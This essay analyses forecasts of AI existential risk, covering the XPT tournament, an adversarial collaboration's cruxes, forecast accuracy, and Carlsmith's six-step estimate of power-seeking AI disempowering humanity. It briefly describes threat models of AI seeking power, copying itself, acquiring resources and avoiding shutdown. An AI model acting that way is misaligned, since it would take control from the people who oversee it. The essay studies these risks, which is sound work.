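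If reciprocal scores do predict long-range accuracy, the lower forecasts deserve more weight. But Hadshar and the institute suggest that superforecasters may have scored better than experts simply because they know what their friends think. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, and superforecasters were better only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

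That would not explain why experts with low estimates also did well. Perhaps people expect others to think as they do. An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3%, and assumes that most people agree, will come close to the superforecasters' answer without any special insight. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal paper on the tournament, provides some evidence for this. It found that people strongly convinced of AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. In any case, five experts are too few to support much of a conclusion.

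### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants were updating their probabilities as evidence came in, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

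That pattern also has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people could give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100 without contradicting themselves. Events were not going to prove the sceptics wrong any sooner, either.

The format probably made persuasion harder. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded from memory. Their team was about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant said they had never changed their mind, or anyone else's, in a comment thread, and would have preferred calls. Among experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so many superforecasters lost the experts who were supposed to persuade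 them.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. He also met many superforecasters who saw recent progress as the latest round of hype in a field with a long history of it, and he found no way to get them to look more closely. He guessed that about half the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different expectations of how powerful AI would become.

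He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. Recruiting so many experts with ties to the movement may well have raised the group's estimates for AI, so the experts' 12% should not be read as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

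But it probably does not explain the whole gap. The experts also put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. That is well above what many effective altruists would say. The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the movement, had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. Across the tournament, people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement may come from differing views of how fragile the world is. One commenter suggested that personality also matters, because experts willing to spend months debating existential risks with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas.

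Reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, asked for more statistical measures and tests in the working paper on the tournament. This was a reasonable request, since the study's AI forecasts come from about 30 experts. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to compare the working paper with the journal version. According to that comparison, some changes might reflect the reviewers' comments, but the request for more statistics had not been met.

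### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Alexander had a simpler explanation for the stalemate. He thought many participants had hardly met the arguments about AI extinction before, and could not absorb them in a few months while also discussing dozens of other questions. The institute tested this in its next study, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which ran in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

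The institute recruited eleven sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters. It also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), recommended many of them.

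Sceptics and concerned participants spent eight weeks debating whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, so the sceptics are unlikely to have ignored the arguments for lack of time.

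| Probability of an existential catastrophe | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

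The two sides understood each other fairly well. At the end, each participant listed the best arguments for both positions, and the two sides' lists largely matched. As arguments against high risk, both sides listed that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. As arguments for concern, both listed that making AI safe is technically difficult and that developers have incentives to be careless.

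The concerned participants' own list of arguments began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, some of them unlikely. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of their case left this out. The omission matters because the claim can turn a low estimate of risk into a high one. If five independent things each have a 50% chance of going wrong, the risk of disaster is about 3% when all five must go wrong to cause it, but about 97% when all five must go right to avoid it. So the sceptics could repeat most of the concerned participants' arguments and still have missed how they fitted together.

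The groups were also far apart when the question included catastrophes short of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%.

### How the cruxes were found and measured

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger one. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for "flash" forecasts of about ten minutes and four questions for more careful forecasts of about an hour. One of the four, on economic growth, ran to 2070.

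For each question, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, P(C), and the probability of an existential catastrophe if it was, P(U | C). The institute calculated the probability if the answer was no. For a concerned participant who puts the catastrophe at 25%, the crux at 20% and the catastrophe at 6.2% if the crux happens, this is:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)] = (0.25 − 0.2 × 0.062) / 0.8 = 29.7%

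Rosenberg and colleagues then worked out the crux's "value of information", which is how much the participant can expect to learn from the answer. Uncertainty about an event with probability p can be measured as:

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 50%. In the example, it starts at 0.562. It falls to 0.232 if the crux happens and rises to 0.608 if it does not, so the expected value is 0.2 × 0.232 + 0.8 × 0.608 = 0.533. The expected reduction is 0.029, or about 5% of the original uncertainty. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. For half of the concerned participants, the expected reduction from the best question on the list was at least 5.3% of that maximum, and for half of the sceptics it was at least 9.5%.

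Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the sceptics, it was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all if the safety researchers had halved theirs. Each group trusted people like itself, presumably because it expected them to change their minds only for good reasons.

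Several popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would not have changed their forecast of the risk after learning whether American economic growth averaged 4% a year up to 2030, or whether the government required tests before companies released AI systems. Progress in AI's abilities also mattered little to the sceptics. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems and 0.10% if it did not.

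The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. To see how much an answer would help, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and looked at the pair in the middle, whom they called Blake and Yael:

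| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the study combined into 22.2%. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the study's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. The gap between this pair would narrow only if dangerous abilities were not found. Finding them would widen it, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's level of worry would hardly change.

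No crux could have moved the sceptics much on average, because a person's possible future beliefs have to average out to their current one. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, cannot think there is more than a 10% chance that they will one day put it at 1% or higher. The result therefore does not show that evidence could not change the sceptics' minds. The median sceptic said that two incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people by 2030 would raise their estimate to 1.3%, but gave them only about a 0.25% chance of happening.

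Participants estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, which is close to a question about a singularity. The median estimate was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and the groups' ranges did not overlap. Ten participants thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

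### Longer periods and different starting points

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never".

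The sceptics thought the last few per cent of tasks could hold AI back for a long time, as had happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would develop more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI but not deploy it widely, perhaps because of the cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put this chance at 4%.

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

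| At least one of these harms from AI | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is a median. Some of the agreement between the two groups comes from the broader definition. Sceptics put the chance that people would misuse AI by 2100 in a way that badly reduced well-being at 4%, compared with 2% for the concerned group. For AI deliberately causing extinction by then, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. The agreement about the year 3023 is also less meaningful than it looks, because people with little basis for a forecast may well choose similar middling numbers.

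Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group noted that many large mammals went extinct on most continents after humans arrived, which makes anything more intelligent than people look dangerous. This group also had more confidence in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

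A commenter on the summary argued that this last difference might not reflect a taste for theory, because anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another commenter agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. That is a fair reason for the concerned group to be less confident, though those records cover only short-term questions.

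Adversarial collaborations often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of researchers who had taken part in one said that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

A more than hundredfold difference in forecasts also need not lead to an equally large disagreement over policy. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance. Some decisions do depend on which group is right, but the groups' short-run forecasts have not so far shown either to be more accurate. On the 38 XPT questions settled by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts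 about equally accurate overall.

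## How forecasts compared with events

The 38 XPT questions resolved by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the whole tournament, presumably because many of the 59 questions asked about several dates. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups made large errors about technology, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating progress in climate technology.

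### AI and climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that later occurred. Three were scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of AI systems. MATH contains mathematics contest problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. The fourth was reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025.

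| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no forecast, the average Brier score is about 1.64 for superforecasters and 1.17 for experts, both worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The four results are not independent, though. Whatever made language models better at exams probably made them better at mathematics too, so the results may be closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

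Earlier forecasts had already underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores through the platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected about 13% on MATH by mid-2022, but the best system scored 50%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) examined the XPT's forecasts for 2024. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although a system called Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50% at about the time those forecasts were due. Some of them may not have heard about it. One XPT participant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's unpublished score, so some of the error came from a lack of information rather than poor judgement.

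Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself above the XPT's AI experts, and the experts above the XPT's superforecasters. The 2024 results did not yet exist, so he used a newer Metaculus forecast in their place. When the institute later scored the two XPT groups, the experts again ranked above the superforecasters.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only for AI. The AI results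 alone therefore do not show that experts are better forecasters of technology.

### Individuals, medians and simple rules

The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations across all 38 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants.

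Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For example, a rule that always predicts no nuclear attack has a perfect score until an attack happens. The success of such rules therefore offers little reassurance about a singularity, which would break the trend.

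The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. A median can't remove an error that most people share, such as expecting slow progress in AI.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

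The institute sorted XPT participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100, because a view shared by accurate forecasters would deserve extra weight. The accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

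A good short-run record therefore gives little basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and the experts' 12%. The result also weakens the argument for trusting the participants with the best reciprocal scores, who gave low estimates of risk. That argument relied partly on the claim that people who predict others' forecasts well also tend to be accurate about near-term events. But participants who were more accurate about near-term events did not tend to give lower estimates of risk.

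Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Nobody knows yet which forecasts about 2100 are accurate, so the institute could compare people's short-run accuracy only with their opinions, not with their long-run accuracy. Skilled forecasters might disagree simply because there is so little evidence.

There could also be a real but modest link that the data don't show. In a sample of 100 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction. Luck in the short-run scores makes a link even harder to detect. If skill and estimates of risk have a true correlation of −0.3, but skill explains only a quarter of the variation in people's scores, the expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is −0.3 × √0.25 = −0.15, which could easily go undetected in a sample of that size.

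The mix of questions is a further limitation. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only for the long run, so the short-run questions gave the two sides few chances to disagree. Questions about unlikely events that did not happen also do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones. The scores covered every subject, and someone who understands the price of hydrogen may know nothing useful about AI. Scoring only the AI questions would be more relevant but would leave even fewer outcomes to judge people by.

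### Eighteen months of newer forecasts

Forecasts made after ChatGPT have often been too low as well, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the LEAP panel, reviewed 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that experts had done better but were still too cautious. These are some of his comparisons:

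| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
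| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI nearly reached the task lengths forecast for the end of 2026 within weeks. Task length is measured by how long the work would take a human expert. When LEAP opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

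The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI reaching this milestone by the end of 2027 at 7%.

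He thinks he made two mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line, although going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Extending a trend can therefore require a lot of judgement. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a straight line gives 8% two years later, but doubling every year gives 16%.

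Todd rates company leaders' forecasts as the best, and only a little too optimistic. He says a reader who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well, though this is a generous standard because it allows up to three times the forecast period. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, also did well. Todd says that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described, though it underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

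Todd's review is useful evidence but a weak test. He chose the forecasts, some of them informal remarks of his own, and he did not apply a scoring rule to all the groups. The timing also favours his conclusion, because a rising quantity can pass a December forecast by September, but nobody can be sure that the forecast was too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may yet prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

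A survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest gives a more mixed picture. As Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports, their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
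| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it for the five benchmarks, which is good calibration, but only 58% did for revenue. AI Digest had recruited most of these forecasters through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical. They also had to forecast only a year ahead. Still, their results show that people who followed AI closely could forecast benchmarks well in 2025, though they underestimated how much customers would pay for AI.

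### From errors about progress to errors about danger

Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In the XPT, too, the more worried group was less wrong about AI progress. People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated its danger, but these results don't establish that.

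That conclusion also requires evidence that the same forecasters have underestimated how likely very powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe once it exists. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends both on this and on how likely people are to build such AI, and test scores are evidence only about how likely people are to build it.

The XPT's follow-up survey shows how much this matters. In figures that Hadshar published with the institute, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. The ones who took the survey had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and they put extinction at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Those numbers fit together if the risk without AGI by 2070 is about 0.11%:

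0.13 × 1% + 0.87 × 0.11% ≈ 0.225%

Suppose they had been far too pessimistic about AI progress, and the right probability of AGI by 2070 was 80%. Their estimate would become:

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.11% ≈ 0.8%

The AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance, and Hadshar reports risks of 2% overall and 6% if AGI arrived. The same change would raise the experts' overall estimate to about 5%. Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress more than triples their estimate, but it is still only about a sixth of the experts'. The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be.

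This calculation is rough, because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other and the 1% and 6% covered extinction from any cause. The 13% is also uncertain. In the tournament itself, the superforecasters who answered a question about the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a 20.5% chance that he would say AGI existed by 2050. That probability is higher than the 13% even though the date is earlier, perhaps because Bostrom's standard is easier to meet than the survey's definition of AGI.

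People who misjudged AI's progress probably understand AI poorly, so their estimates of its danger deserve less trust too. But those estimates could be too high or too low, since someone who understands AI poorly could overestimate how hard it is to control. Doubt should raise the very lowest estimates, but it can't show whether the right figure is 0.5% or 10%.

The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said beforehand that their estimates would hardly change if AI solved novel mathematical problems. Keeping their estimates low after AI's successes in mathematics would therefore be consistent with that statement, though they may be wrong about the danger.

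The link between worry and accuracy is not well established either. The two groups compared in the XPT differed in many other ways, including their ties to effective altruism. Among the AI Digest respondents, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate about benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Evidence that could supply the missing step

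Some of the AI Digest questions were more directly about risk. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI thinks the forecast was too low mainly because many respondents doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Forecasters did better on cybersecurity and on models acting autonomously, giving chances of 60% and 65% that OpenAI would raise those ratings from "low" to "medium". It raised both. However, these ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not how often anyone tries or whether other defences stop them.

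Better evidence would show whether growing abilities lead to actual harm. Researchers could track whether attacks and near misses increase as AI improves, and whether developers can still correct or shut down more capable systems. Forecasters could also record conditional forecasts, such as the losses they expect from AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2029 if AI reaches a certain ability by 2028. If AI did reach that ability, researchers could score the forecast of harm separately from the forecast of progress. AI models probably match superforecasters on ordinary questions, so they might supply many of these forecasts, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists their skill at conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges.

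*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends holding frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and searching for early measures that predict later abilities. These would help show who understands AI progress, but judging who understands the danger would require matching questions about harm.

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91. Only five AI experts answered, so even a "yes" would be weak evidence about experts in general.

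Other questions cover spending on computer research, the software industry's share of the American economy, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. The answers could show whether AI's abilities are changing the economy, which is more directly related to danger than a benchmark score is. Once the questions resolve, the institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views on long-run risk.

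The XPT's direct question about an AI catastrophe by 2030 will probably be much less informative. Superforecasters put the chance at 0.01% and experts at 0.35%. If no catastrophe happens, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003. Smaller harms are more common, so they can provide evidence much sooner.

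## Estimates built from chains of conditions

A forecaster can split a disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The formula is always true, but the answer is only as accurate as the individual estimates, and it leaves out any disaster that happens in another way.

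### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The report concerns AI that makes and carries out plans, understands what it could gain from having power over people, and outperforms the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith worries that instrumental convergence might lead a system with slightly wrong goals to seek power and keep it.

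He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Permanent loss of control could count as one even if nobody died.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build it | 80% | 52% |
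| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for doubting each step. Companies might find that collections of specialised systems do the work just as well as one system that plans, which would weaken their incentive to build one. Testing might reveal most unsafe systems before anyone uses them. Smaller accidents might prompt people to act before the damage reached $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. People might still regain control after that much damage.

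He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he entered low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which arguments he had in mind.

In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which steps he had changed his mind about. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, for example from 65% to 75% or from 40% to 46%, would be enough to double the total. In November 2025, when he left to join the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That is a broader claim, with no deadline and no list of steps.

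### The superforecasters' version

Good Judgment Inc. asked superforecasters to rate the same six steps. They worked alone at first, then questioned each other on a shared platform, and made their final forecasts in May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for the project.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Carlsmith's figure divided by theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.8 |
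| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the chain. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build powerful AI and will find it hard to make safe, twice his figure. They were much more optimistic about the later steps. The widest gap in percentage points is over whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but the disempowerment step lowers their total the most because their estimate for it is only an eighth of his.

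Carlsmith regards the catastrophe step as largely an ethical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities only to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is about events rather than values. He did not move far towards their figures, but he said that results like these had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own argument.

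When the superforecasters estimated the probability of all six steps at once, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate steps. This may mean that multiplying understates the risk, but medians can produce such a gap even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps, the first person at 50% and 10%, the second at 10% and 50%, and the third at 10% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the three people's own products are 5%, 5% and 1%, with a median of 5%.

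The superforecasters' answers to a differently worded question implied an even higher risk. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that AGI outside human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, which multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline probably explains some of the increase, but the chain also required several conditions that this question did not, such as a trillion dollars of damage.

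### Objections to multiplying

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should avoid this kind of calculation altogether. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

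Yudkowsky's main objection is that people fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. A Trump who had won four stages was a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in 2015. The same can happen when several steps have a common cause. Suppose that controlling AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that developers rely on three safeguards. If control is hard, each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Any one safeguard then has a 50% chance of failing, and somebody who treats them as independent will put the chance that all three fail at 12.5%. The right answer is:

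0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

Yudkowsky also argues that people avoid very high probabilities, so a long list of steps can make anything look unlikely. If ten steps each have a 95% chance, all ten happen 60% of the time. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 80% would put the chance of all ten at 11% at most. A sceptic can lower the total further by adding steps.

His other objection is that people overlook alternative routes. Carlsmith accepts this one and calls his own estimate a lower bound, since someone might, for instance, build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his steps. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares thinks the structure should be reversed. The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Soares treats catastrophe as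 something that any one of several conditions could cause. The concerned participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had similarly argued that survival would require many things to go right.

Carlsmith replies that a possible bias in one method doesn't make another method better. Someone who estimates the probability of a catastrophe directly can overlook how many conditions it requires, and some events do require many. To check his result, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak confirmation, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

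Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building his model he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks that setting out the steps helps people who would otherwise have little basis for an estimate, and makes them less likely to forget what could go wrong. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters used the technique all the time.

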